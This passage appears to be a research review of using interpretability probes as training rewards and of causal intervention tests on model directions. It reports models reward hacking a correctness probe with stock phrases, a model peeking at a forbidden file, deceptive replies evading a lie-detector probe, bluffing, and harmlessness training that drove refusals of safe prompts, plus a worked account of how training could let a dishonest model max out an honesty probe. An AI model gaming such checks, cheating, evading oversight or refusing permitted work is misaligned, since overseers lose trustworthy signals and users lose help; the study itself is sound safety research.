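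A developer could instead reward the refusal reading on harmful requests and penalize it on harmless ones, which targets selectivity directly. This approach needs examples from all four cells and reliable labels for which requests are harmful. It also doesn't address harm that no refusal would prevent, such as a dangerous dosage in a confident answer to an ordinary medical question.

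## What changes when a probe score becomes the reward

The failures described earlier for training on harm, refusal or wording signals were hypothetical, but several groups have trained models on probe scores and measured what the models did afterward. The most direct experiment concerns arithmetic rather than honesty or harmlessness, which means a short program can check every answer.

### An accurate probe for correct answers

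In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project report, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model, to play Countdown. Each problem gives three or four numbers and a target. The model reasons in writing, then gives an equation that must use every number once and reach the target. A program called a verifier awards 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for anything else.

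They took a model already trained on worked solutions (the supervised model) and trained it for 100 steps on the verifier's reward, which raised the accuracy of its first equation from 29 to 55 percent. They then fitted a linear probe to this verifier-trained model's activations at the token that closes the reasoning, just before the equation. On new problems, the probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.982 whether the equation would be correct. Using the probe to pick one of 16 attempts raised accuracy from 54.9 to 67.0 percent.

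Steering along the probe's direction at the same token did no better than steering along a random one, and Yeung and Ramaswamy call the probe's direction causally inert. The test used only 97 partly written answers, so each comparison has a standard error of about 7 points and could have missed a moderate effect. The steering was also applied late, when the model had probably already settled on an equation.

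### The probe as the only reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the verifier's reward with the probe's estimate that the answer would be correct. They did this twice, once from the verifier-trained model and once from the supervised model. They still recorded the verifier's score for each attempt but didn't use it for training. No gradient passed through the probe. As in *Features as Rewards*, a separate copy of the model processed each attempt, but Yeung and Ramaswamy updated the copy every round.

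| Step | Verifier-trained start: probe | Verifier-trained start: verifier | Supervised start: probe | Supervised start: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The verifier column probably overstates accuracy at the end, because it seems to be an average that includes the 0.1 given for readable but wrong equations. On held-out problems, the accuracy of the first equation fell from 55.0 to 23.6 percent in one run and from 29.0 to 7.3 percent in the other.

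A developer who started from the verifier-trained model and checked after 20 steps would have seen the probe and verifier scores both slightly up, and might reasonably have continued. When training started from the supervised model, the verifier's score had already fallen by a third by step 20. The probe came from the verifier-trained model's activations and overrated the supervised model from the beginning.

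The probe's position probably made things worse. It read the activation before the model wrote its equation, so the reward depended entirely on the reasoning, and the model had no incentive to write an equation that worked. A high score might have been harder to get from a probe that read the finished equation.

Yeung and Ramaswamy blame stock phrases. They counted seven kinds of marker in the reasoning, including "let me", "step by step" and claims to have verified the result. In the verifier-trained model, 15 percent of answers contained at least three kinds, and the count correlated with correctness at 0.32. In the model trained on the probe reward after supervised training, every answer contained at least three, and the correlation was 0.03. One of its answers began with a promise to analyze the problem step by step, then gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, for a target of 25.

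This is good evidence that the phrases spread without the arithmetic, but weaker evidence that they raised the score. The 15 percent comes from a different model than the one this run started from, and Yeung and Ramaswamy give no count for the supervised model. The correlation could hardly have been high once every answer was full of markers and only 8 percent were correct. A correlation of 0.32 is also much too weak to explain an AUROC of 0.982, so the probe must have used a good deal besides the phrases, which may just be the most visible part of what training changed.

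A direct test would add the phrases to wrong answers, or remove them, and measure how the score changes. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports a similar test for process reward models, separate models that grade each step of an argument. Training on one of them raised the reward from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. Rephrasing the answers suggested that nearly half of the gain came from style. So this kind of failure also occurs with reward models that aren't probes, as we would expect from Nanda's argument about proxies.

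### Whether training made the direction causal

Yeung and Ramaswamy repeated the steering test on the model that started from verifier training and ended with a probe score of 0.99. They conclude that training on the probe turned a direction with no causal effect into a partly causal one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Steering strength | Before: probe direction | Before: random direction | After: probe direction | After: random direction |
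|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| 0.5 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 25.3 | 21.1 |
| 1 | 59.8 | 57.7 | 25.3 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 22.7 |

The claim depends on the probe direction's 8.3-point advantage over the random direction at strength 1. That advantage is the largest of the three strengths and is about 1.4 standard errors if the samples are treated as independent. At strength 2, the random direction did better by 5.2 points. At strength 1, the probe direction raised accuracy by 1.6 points, or one or two answers, and the rest of the gap came from the random direction lowering accuracy.

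The claim is also that the advantage changed, and that change is even less certain. At strength 1, the advantage rose from 2.1 to 8.3 points, an increase of about 0.7 standard errors.

They also steered the same model along the direction of a second correctness probe, which training had not targeted and which was nearly at right angles to the first. At strength 1, this did 1.5 points worse than steering along a random direction. This is a sensible control, but the difference between the two probe directions is only about 1.2 standard errors. These 97 samples don't establish that training can turn a correlate into a driver, though the idea is interesting and would be easy to test with a few thousand.

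The collapse in accuracy is much better supported, since it happened in both runs and is many times the sampling error. It still comes from an unreviewed student project on one task and one very small model. The project replicated the probe's accuracy results on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but did not repeat the training on the probe's score.

### Keeping the verifier in the reward

In another variant, Yeung and Ramaswamy started from the supervised model and multiplied the two scores:

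reward = probe × verifier

A wrong equation can then receive a reward of at most 0.1, however high its probe score. A correct one receives its full probe score, so a correct equation that scores only 0.3 is still rewarded more than any wrong one. After 100 steps, 61.1 percent of first equations were correct, compared with 58.3 percent when training on the verifier alone. The difference isn't significant when counting one attempt per problem (p ≈ 0.18).

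Using the product as the reward still leaves an incentive to raise the probe score. A correct answer with a probe score of 0.9 gets three times the reward of a correct answer with a score of 0.3, so stock phrases that raise the score could still spread. Yeung and Ramaswamy don't report how common these phrases were in this run.

Another experiment used the probe only for selection. At each step, the model made eight attempts at a problem, and training used the four that the probe rated highest, with the verifier's score as the reward. Accuracy was 59.8 percent, which was again not a clear improvement.

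They conclude that a probe is safer the less gradient signal it supplies. But every variant that worked also kept an exact verifier in the reward, and the one that failed had none. The experiments therefore can't separate the effect of limiting the probe from that of having a verifier, and developers have no exact verifier for honesty.

Other projects also combine a probe with a separate check. In *Drop the Act* (2026), a correctness checker assigns the reward, and the probe only decides whether an attempt keeps it. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), a validity check filters out invalid model-written tasks, and the probe ranks the rest. The same paper points out that a probe can classify test examples well but provide almost no training signal, because it gives nearly the same score to everything the current model writes. The paper therefore measures how much the reward varies across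 the starting model's outputs before using that reward for training.

A check does more than limit the damage from a bad score. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, with no probe in the reward. The reward paid b for an unproved claim that the statement follows, and r for a claim that it doesn't, if the model supported this with a list of everything that does follow and a checker accepted the list. When a statement doesn't follow, the unproved claim is a bluff that always pays. If the checker accepts a share p of the lists, honesty pays better when

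p × r > b

The starting model's p was 0.77, so with r equal to b, bluffing paid about 30 percent more.

One experiment compared the checker's reward with one given to honest verdicts at random, at the rate the starting model would have earned from the checker. With p × r at 0.95 of b, just short of the threshold, four models trained with the checker ended 68 to 85 percent honest, while all four trained with the random reward collapsed into bluffing. Unlike the random reward, the checker's average reward rose as the lists improved.

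### Toxicity, with replies scored in advance

Wehner and Fritz trained on a probe score with no other check in the reward and got a much better result. They had a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training reply to toxic online comments. A text classifier labeled 500 of its replies as toxic or not, and they trained a linear probe to predict those labels from the average activation over each reply.

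They then built preference pairs from five replies that the original model produced for each of 10,000 prompts. The reply with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the reply with the highest became the rejected one. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. For comparison, they also built pairs with the text classifier and with the averaged scores of ten probes.

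| Source of the preferences | Toxic replies | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23% | |
| One probe | 14% | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.992 |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.770 |

Training on the probe reduced toxicity from 23 to 14 percent, and new probes could still detect the remaining toxicity. But these rates come from 100 prompts and one training run per condition. The drop is about 1.7 standard errors if the two sets of replies are independent, and the models trained on the probe and on the classifier differ by only three or four toxic replies. The classifier also graded the results, which favored the model trained on it.

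Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-based preferences encourage the model to keep the features the probe reads. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the model trains on pairs of texts whichever method is used to choose them, and it never receives a probe score. The pairs chosen with the probe may instead differ in ways the model already represents clearly. The AUROCs may also be noisy, since few toxic replies remained.

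The researchers ran no causal test on the probe directions and say they can't tell whether the model stopped representing toxic content or only stopped writing it. The distinction would matter more for honesty than it does for toxicity, because a reply can sound candid and still be a lie, whereas a reply with no insults isn't toxic even if the model still represents toxic content.

Their other method gave weaker results. They fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty, with gradients passing through the probe. Fine-tuning raised toxicity from 22 to 38 percent without the penalty and to 35 percent with it. Penalties up to 1,000 times as large, with ten probes, gave rates between 32 and 42 percent, with no consistent trend.

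### Penalizing a forbidden action, rewarding harmlessness

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments from Goodfire. In one, Qwen3.5-9B played a version of Countdown in which it had to open a file to get the numbers. The prompt gave only a range for the target and told the model not to read a second file, which contained the exact target.

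When trained on the task reward alone, the model learned to open the forbidden file in every attempt within about ten updates. The researchers then subtracted a penalty from the reward, based on the highest score any token reached along a direction for cheating. Peeking at the file nearly vanished, and the model solved 96 to 98 percent of problems without it. Penalizing a random direction did not have this effect, so the result depended on the information in the cheating direction. The trained models also stopped peeking in a chess task they had never trained on, where the original model peeked in 30 percent of games.

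This is a favorable case for a probe reward. One of the directions came from activations at the moment the model called a tool, so it measured the forbidden action itself rather than a correlate. Cheating also had an easy alternative. The target was always the lowest number in the range, and a model could learn this pattern instead of peeking. The researchers counted using the pattern as honest.

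In another experiment, Fel and colleagues used an internal score as the only reward for harmlessness, with a penalty for drifting too far from a teacher model. They took the mean difference between harmful and safe answers and trained the model to write text that scored low along it, as measured in a frozen copy of the model. They compared this with Libon and colleagues' earlier method, which passes gradients through a probe on the model's own activations. The harm score is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of answers to harmful requests.

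| Model | Training | Harm score | Safe prompts answered | Other safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 0.70 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | Gradients through a probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B | Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | None | 0.71 | 98% | 89% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | Gradients through a probe | 0.19 | 90% | 86% |
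| Llama 3 8B, refusal removed | Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 86% | 81% |

The reward from the frozen copy almost eliminated harmful answers, but part of the improvement came from refusing more prompts of every kind. The researchers chose the least harmful checkpoint that still answered at least 80 percent of the safe prompts in the fourth column, and the Mistral model answered exactly 80 percent. It answered only 67 percent of the safe prompts that they hadn't used to choose the checkpoint.

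With longer training, the answers turned into long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which also score low for harm. This is roughly what one would expect from a score that measures harmful content but not helpfulness. Each setting had a single run, and the two methods differ in both the direction they use and how they apply it, so the table doesn't show which difference mattered.

### Training on lie-detector labels

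Few experiments reward a model for its score on an honesty probe. Most work that puts a deception probe directly into the reward examines whether models learn to evade it, and whether they do depends heavily on how the training limits drift. The largest honesty experiment uses a probe less directly.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests a procedure called SOLiD on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, using DolusChat's pairs of honest and dishonest replies. A linear probe scores both replies in each pair from the original model's activations and flags suspected lies. A careful simulated labeler judges the flagged replies, and a gullible one judges the rest. A reward model that reads text is trained on these labels, and the language model is then trained on the reward model's score.

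An unflagged lie gets 2 points, any truthful reply 1 point, and a flagged lie −1. The chance that the labels prefer the lie over the truth is then

e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73 for an unflagged lie

e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e¹) = 0.12 for a flagged one

If the probe catches 99 percent of lies, the labels favor the lie in about 13 percent of pairs. If it catches 60 percent, that share rises to 36 percent (0.6 × 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.73). The labels still favor the truth in most pairs, but a reward model that can distinguish missed lies from caught ones may learn to reward the missed ones.

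With the probe catching 99 percent of lies, the share of replies that were deceptive and that the probe missed fell from 34 percent in the smallest trained model to 14 percent in the largest. Better probes don't explain the whole drop, since larger models were also less deceptive before the final stage of training. The data are also more favorable than a real project would have, because every pair contains one honest reply and one lie.

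The smallest Qwen model in the study, with 600 million parameters, learned to open nearly all of its replies with "Unfortunately", followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you". This wording sounds honest whether or not the reply is truthful, though many of the replies were. The larger Llama models showed only mild habits of this kind.

Fel and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B, measured by how often the model dropped an answer when a user objected. They used a direction that produces sycophancy when added by steering. Using this direction to adjust the reward worked no better than training less, probably because fewer than 1 percent of the training pairs looked sycophantic, which left very few to adjust. Penalizing how much the model's preference between two replies depended on the direction kept sycophancy near its starting level and preserved most of the gains from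 training.

In Bottman and Oblomkov's easier task, a truth probe fitted before training could still detect whether the statement followed, even after the model had collapsed into bluffing. A reward for representing the truth clearly would therefore not have penalized the bluffs. To penalize them, the reward would have to compare the probe's reading with the model's output.

### Explaining the different outcomes

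| Experiment | Text the probe scores | Other check | Easy way to a better score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, probe alone | New attempts at every step | None | Stock reasoning phrases | Accuracy fell by more than half |
| Countdown, probe × verifier | New attempts at every step | Exact verifier | Phrases help only if the answer is right | No clear change |
| Toxicity | Five replies per prompt, once | None | Milder wording | Fewer toxic replies |
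| Forbidden file | New attempts at every step | Task reward | Leaving the file closed | Peeking nearly vanished |
| Harmful requests | New replies at every step | Limit on drift | Refusing or moralizing | Less harm, more refusals of safe prompts |
| Lie-detector labels | Fixed pairs, once | Simulated labelers | Honest-sounding openings | Less undetected deception in larger models |

These experiments differ in too many ways to be confident in any single explanation, but some of the differences have predictable effects.

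When the probe scores a fixed set of replies, training can only favor features that some of those replies already have. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of five replies scores about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The probe never scores anything the trained model writes later. In the Countdown runs, by contrast, the probe scored new attempts for 100 steps. Any phrase that raised the score became more common, and the next round could build on it. Scoring in advance limits this pressure but doesn't remove it, because DPO on fixed pairs can still exaggerate whatever separates the preferred replies from the rejected ones.

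A safe limit on a model's drift is hard to set in advance. SOLiD holds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model at 0.15. In Countdown, the run from the verifier-trained model reached 0.10 at step 30 with little loss of accuracy, and the damage came after it passed 0.23. The run from the supervised model already had a probe score of 0.86 and was losing accuracy when its divergence reached 0.15. The papers may not compute the divergence in the same way, but even within one project, a limit of 0.15 would have protected only the verifier-trained model.

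How easily a model can produce the correlate probably matters most when nothing else checks the answer. A small model can easily produce a phrase, but correct arithmetic is hard for it. In the two-variable model, the driver rises least under these conditions. Writing a milder reply is easy too, but a milder reply is what the developer wanted. Honesty probes could resemble either case, depending on whether telling the truth or sounding truthful is easier for the model.

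Developers can try to stop a probe from relying on a correlate before they use its score to train a model. Yeung and Ramaswamy propose fitting the Countdown probe to correct and incorrect solutions rewritten in the same neutral prose, so that stock phrases no longer predict correctness. They did not test whether such a probe would still be accurate or remain reliable when used as a reward.

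## What interventions establish, and whether a proven driver is a safe target

The third view relies on intervention tests, which can also be misleading. An intervention may push activations outside their normal range, or work through a pathway that ordinary inputs don't activate. It may also degrade the model's output in general, or make the model favor a word such as "True" without changing its judgment of whether a statement is true.

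### Activations that no input produces

An interchange intervention uses only values that occur on real inputs, but it can combine them in ways that never occur. Suppose a layer's activations have two entries and fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the center. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping entries causes this problem for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the entries. They also found that mean-difference interventions, sparse autoencoders and a version of Distributed Alignment Search all produced activations measurably outside the natural distribution.

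This can be harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a component is positive, lowering it from 3 to 0.5 leaves the output unchanged, even if the new combination never occurs naturally. But Grant and colleagues also construct a harmful case, and it involves the mean difference, which is often the best direction for steering. An activation with four entries feeds three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

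unit 2 = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network answers A if any unit is above zero and B otherwise. There are two inputs of each kind, and the mean difference between the two kinds is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Input | Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
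| First B | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Second B | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, steered | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering changes both B answers to A, but the answers alone don't show that it does so through different units. For the first B input, it works only through unit 3, which is off for all four real inputs. For the second, it works through unit 1, which is also used for one of the A inputs.

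As a check, Grant and colleagues move the steered activation to the nearest weighted average of real A activations, and the effect disappears. But an average of real activations can be just as unnatural as a steered one. Here the nearest average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the exact midpoint of the network's two A activations. All three units are zero at that point, so the network answers B.

The effect of steering can also depend on context. In an extension of the example, unit 3 and a number set by the context both contribute to a third answer, C. The steered first B input produces C once that number exceeds 0.75, while an unsteered input produces C only above 1.25. Steering could therefore look fine on every test prompt and still cause strange behavior elsewhere. Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report how far an intervention moves activations from their natural distribution and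 test it in varied contexts.

They also added a penalty to the search for a direction. The penalty pulls each altered activation toward the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty moved altered activations closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. On artificial data, directions found with the penalty transferred better to new classes. They caution that keeping activations close to natural ones reduces the risk of triggering a hidden pathway but doesn't eliminate it.

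### A dormant pathway in two dimensions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a more specific problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A direction can have two parts, one that varies with a concept but affects nothing, and one that affects the output but never varies. A two-entry version of their toy network illustrates this.

The network receives a number x and should output x. The number reaches the output by a route that bypasses the layer under study. Inside the layer, the first entry copies x, but nothing reads it. The second entry is always 0, but the output would respond if it changed:

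h = (x, 0)

output = x + 2h₂

Take the unit direction v = (1, 1)/√2. Since v·h = x/√2, a probe along v reads x perfectly. Now run an interchange along v with a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5:

1. The base activation is (1, 0) and measures 1/√2 along v. The source is (5, 0) and measures 5/√2.
2. The difference is 4/√2, so the intervention adds (4/√2)v, which is (2, 2).
3. The altered activation is (3, 2), and the output is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

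The output equals the source's value, as if v carried x. But replacing the whole layer with the source's activation (5, 0) leaves the output at 1, because the layer plays no part in the normal computation. The intervention on v turned a difference in the first entry into a change in the second, which activated a pathway that no input uses.

Steering and ablation don't expose the problem either. Adding v raises the output by 1.41. Removing the component along v turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which gives an output of 1 − 1 = 0, as if the number had been erased from the model. A direction can therefore have a perfect probe score and pass all three intervention tests in a layer that normally has no effect on the output.

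Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. When a sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give something away, the model names Mary, who has been mentioned only once, as the recipient. The researchers used Distributed Alignment Search to find two directions for the order of the names. One was inside a single layer's MLP, which processes each token's activation separately, and the other was in the residual stream, the running activation that every layer adds to. They measured how much swapping activations along each direction reduced the model's log-odds for the right name over the wrong one. A reduction above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

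| What they replaced | Reduction in log-odds | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, minus the part with no effect on the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The MLP's whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, minus the part that key later components can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

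The MLP direction had a large effect even though replacing the entire MLP activation made the model favor the correct name slightly more. Such directions are probably common, because the MLP maps 3,072 hidden dimensions to only 768 output dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in the hidden space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

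The residual stream is less exposed to this problem because everything earlier layers compute for a token has to pass through it. This is somewhat reassuring about the truth directions Marks and Tegmark steered along, which were in the residual stream.

### The reply from the search method's developers

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and object to the main test for detecting one. The test removes the part of a direction that has no effect on the output and checks whether the intervention still works. In the original toy network, a third entry in the layer carries x to the output, and Makelov and colleagues treat it as the genuine carrier, but part of its direction has no effect on the output. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, an intervention meant to change the output from 1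 to 5 raised it only to 1.8, 20 percent of the intended change. The test would therefore reject the direction that its designers consider correct.

They also interpret the GPT-2 result differently, as a failure to find anything, because the MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers. Log-odds can fall by half without any change in behavior, as when the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. In a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted that way may do nothing more general than make the model return one particular answer.

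The criticism of the removal test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between genuine and dormant directions is artificial in their toy network, because rotating the axes swaps the two directions' roles. The case for a dormant pathway in GPT-2 is still fairly strong, since it also rests on the comparison with the whole MLP. Makelov and colleagues defend using log-odds because several components often share a job, so three components that each shift the log-odds by half could together change the answer. They also tested the GPT-2 name directions on new names and sentence templates, so the objection about fitting to one pair doesn't apply there.

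Comparing the effect of swapping along a direction with the effect of replacing its whole layer is a useful check, but it can miss a dormant pathway. In the three-entry network, replacing the whole layer changes the output from 1 to 5, and so does swapping along either the genuine direction or the dormant one. The comparison reveals a dormant pathway only when the real signal doesn't pass through that layer.

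### How much a flexible map can prove

Distributed Alignment Search looks for a linear direction. A model may not store every concept along a line, so some researchers want to use nonlinear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines what happens if the map can be any reversible function.

The theory behind these searches is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if some map links the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, so that interventions on either have matching effects. Sutter and colleagues prove that, given an unrestricted map, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

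- the possible inputs can be listed one by one;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- some activation at every layer produces each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can in effect recover the input, compute what the algorithm would do, and return an activation that leads to the right output. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network.

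They tested this on the same kind of name-completion task, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their nonlinear maps reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every step, including before training. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's actual performance more closely.

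Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, not that researchers could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. The learned map failed when the training and test sentences used different names. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results more believable but say they can't justify that intuition formally, and a linear map sometimes did better than the model itself.

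The theorem applies to attempts to find an "honesty variable" with a powerful nonlinear search. It doesn't undermine steering along a fixed mean difference, which involves no flexible map. The natural safeguards are to test on new subjects and to repeat the search on a randomly initialized copy of the model, much as Hewitt and Liang used random labels to see how much a probe could memorize. Linear searches need these checks too, given the direction Makelov and colleagues found through random MLP weights.

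### Damaged output and favored words

An intervention that makes a model incoherent will change its answers, including its lies. Tiwari and colleagues guarded against this by requiring every reply to remain a valid "True" or "False", and every reply did. Their most effective removals also took away only 5.7 percent of the activation's length on average. But a model could lose its ability to reason and still produce one of two permitted words, so an honesty test should also check longer replies.

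Their random control was also weak, because removing random features barely changed the model's next-word probabilities. Removing the features shared by the probe and the model changed them by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.11. A fairer control would disturb the model as much as removing the candidate features does. Researchers should measure that disturbance on unrelated text, as Sadeghi and Becker did, because on the test prompts a changed answer also changes the next-word probabilities.

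When steering makes a model favor one word, the effect is harder to notice. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, nearly all the changed answers went from "True" to "False", regardless of whether the statements were true. Pairing each statement with its negation exposes this bias. If steering makes the model answer "True" to both "Chicago is in Canada" and "Chicago is not in Canada", it has shifted a word preference, and exactly one of the two answers is right. Randomly changing the reply labels, so that "A" sometimes means true and sometimes false, tests for the same bias.

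### A test protocol for an honesty direction

Gupta and colleagues argue that claims about what a model does, how much that matters in use, and what causes it internally need different evidence. Calling a direction a driver of honesty is a causal claim, and the evidence for it must include an outcome that only honesty would produce.

Suppose a sales assistant consistently says in neutral conversation that a laptop's battery lasts 8 hours. The battery actually lasts 10 hours, and the system prompt instructs the assistant to tell customers 14. Researchers then steer the assistant toward "honesty".

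| Reply after steering | What the direction probably affects |
|---|---|
| "8 hours" | Honest reporting, or obedience to the system prompt |
| "10 hours" | Factual accuracy |
| "14 hours, though results may vary" | Cautious tone |
| "I can't give a figure" | Willingness to answer |
| Garbled or irrelevant text | General functioning |

To separate honesty from obedience, the system prompt can also include a harmless instruction, such as to answer in one sentence, which a more honest model should still follow. Using numbers also lets a simple program score the replies instead of an AI judge. When Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of model outputs with different AI judges and cutoffs, the measured rate of misalignment ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

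With many questions of this kind, a full test could run as follows:

1. Establish what the model represents as true by asking each question neutrally in several wordings. Keep only consistent answers, and include enough wrong ones to separate honesty from accuracy.
2. Find the direction on one set of subjects and test it on another.
3. Add the direction, remove it, and swap values along it between honest and dishonest runs. Keep the component along it within the range found on real inputs, and report how far the whole activation moves from natural ones.
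4. Compare the effect with that of replacing the layer's whole activation.
5. Repeat the test with random directions and with directions for obedience, caution, refusal and likely wording. Scale each one to cause the same side effects on unrelated text.
6. Check that long replies stay coherent and that ordinary abilities survive.
7. Vary the wording, the reply labels and the reason for lying.

An intervention experiment needs enough questions and enough controls. With 1,000 questions in each of two independent conditions, the standard error of the difference is at most 2.2 percentage points, so a true difference of 5 points would usually be visible. A single random direction is a poor control because its effect might be unusually strong or weak. With 99 random directions, a candidate direction that was no better than random would beat all of them only 1 percent of the time.

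Failures at different steps have different implications.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Adding the direction works, but removing it does nothing | It can produce honesty, but the model doesn't depend on it |
| Removing it works, but adding it does nothing | The model needs it, along with something else |
| The direction works, but replacing the whole layer doesn't | The intervention has activated a dormant pathway |
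| Random directions work equally well | Any disturbance of that size interferes with lying |
| The obedience direction works equally well | The effect may come from weaker obedience |
| It works only with one wording or set of labels | It affects a word preference or a narrow habit |
| It works only at unusually large strengths | The effect may depend on activations that never occur naturally |

Passing every step would be good evidence that a direction drives honest reporting in that model, for the kinds of lie tested. The protocol would still miss some problems. In the three-entry network, the dormant direction would pass the whole-layer comparison, and researchers can't match controls for a correlate they haven't thought of.

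### Whether passing makes a direction safe to train on

The main argument for training on a proven driver is that changing it changes the behavior. If the reward depends only on the driver, any rise in the score should improve the behavior somewhat, at least at the start of training. Testing whether something is a driver also takes few resources compared with a failed training run.

But the test describes one version of the model, and training changes the weights that made the direction a driver. A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how this could go wrong. Let d be the activation along the direction, and let the honesty of a reply be

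y = k × d

where k is how strongly later layers respond to d. Before training, k = 1, so raising d makes replies more honest. Suppose the task rewards dishonest replies, with the most reward at y = −1, while the probe rewards d = 1. If k can't change, the two rewards conflict. If training can change k, setting k = −1 and d = 1 satisfies both. The direction still drives behavior, but in the opposite sense, and the dishonest model gets the best possible probe score.

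Repeating the intervention test during training would reveal the reversal. A developer could also freeze the layers after the direction, which would keep k fixed, but the model might then lie through other directions that those layers already use. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that drive refusal in the same model, and several may drive honesty too. If a frozen copy of the original model computes the score, changes to the student's k don't affect it, but the student can still learn to write text that the copy scores too highly.

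An intervention also shows a direction's effect only over the range of values tested. Suppose researchers test values between 0 and 2 because those are the values real inputs produce. If training pushes the average to 6, the test doesn't show what later layers will do. In the example with four-entry activations, a modest push was enough to switch on a unit that no real input activated.

Training can also raise a score without using the part of the direction that affects the output. In the dormant-pathway example, the score is (h₁ + h₂)/√2. Raising h₁ or h₂ by the same amount improves the score equally, but only raising h₂ changes the output. An intervention along v moves both entries together, so it can't show that training could move just one. A developer would also need to test the parts of a direction separately, which is difficult when it has thousands of entries.

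Finally, a driver of one output may not drive what the developer values. Refusal directions also cause refusals of harmless requests, and the confidence direction that Kumaran and colleagues tested makes a model guess more. Both would pass a well-run causal test for the behavior they were named after. The sales assistant's answer of "8 hours" would be honest but still mislead a customer, so a developer who wanted customers to get the right figure would also need accuracy.

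### Using causal directions during training

The nearest evidence comes from two projects that used directions to influence training without rewarding the model for its position along them. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues built directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They used system prompts to encourage or discourage each trait in a model, then subtracted the average activations for replies without the trait from the average for replies with it. Adding a direction made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B display the trait, so these directions passed a steering test.

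Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on various datasets, many containing harmful or mistaken answers. The further the activations shifted along a trait's direction, the more the finished model displayed that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. To prevent the change, they added the unwanted direction to the activations during fine-tuning and stopped afterward. Suppose the data would move a model 3 units toward sycophancy. If steering already supplies those 3 units, fine-tuning puts little pressure on the weights to change in that way, and when the steering ends, the model returns to roughly where it started. Steering during fine-tuning limited the traits and generally preserved MMLU scores better than subtracting the direction after training.

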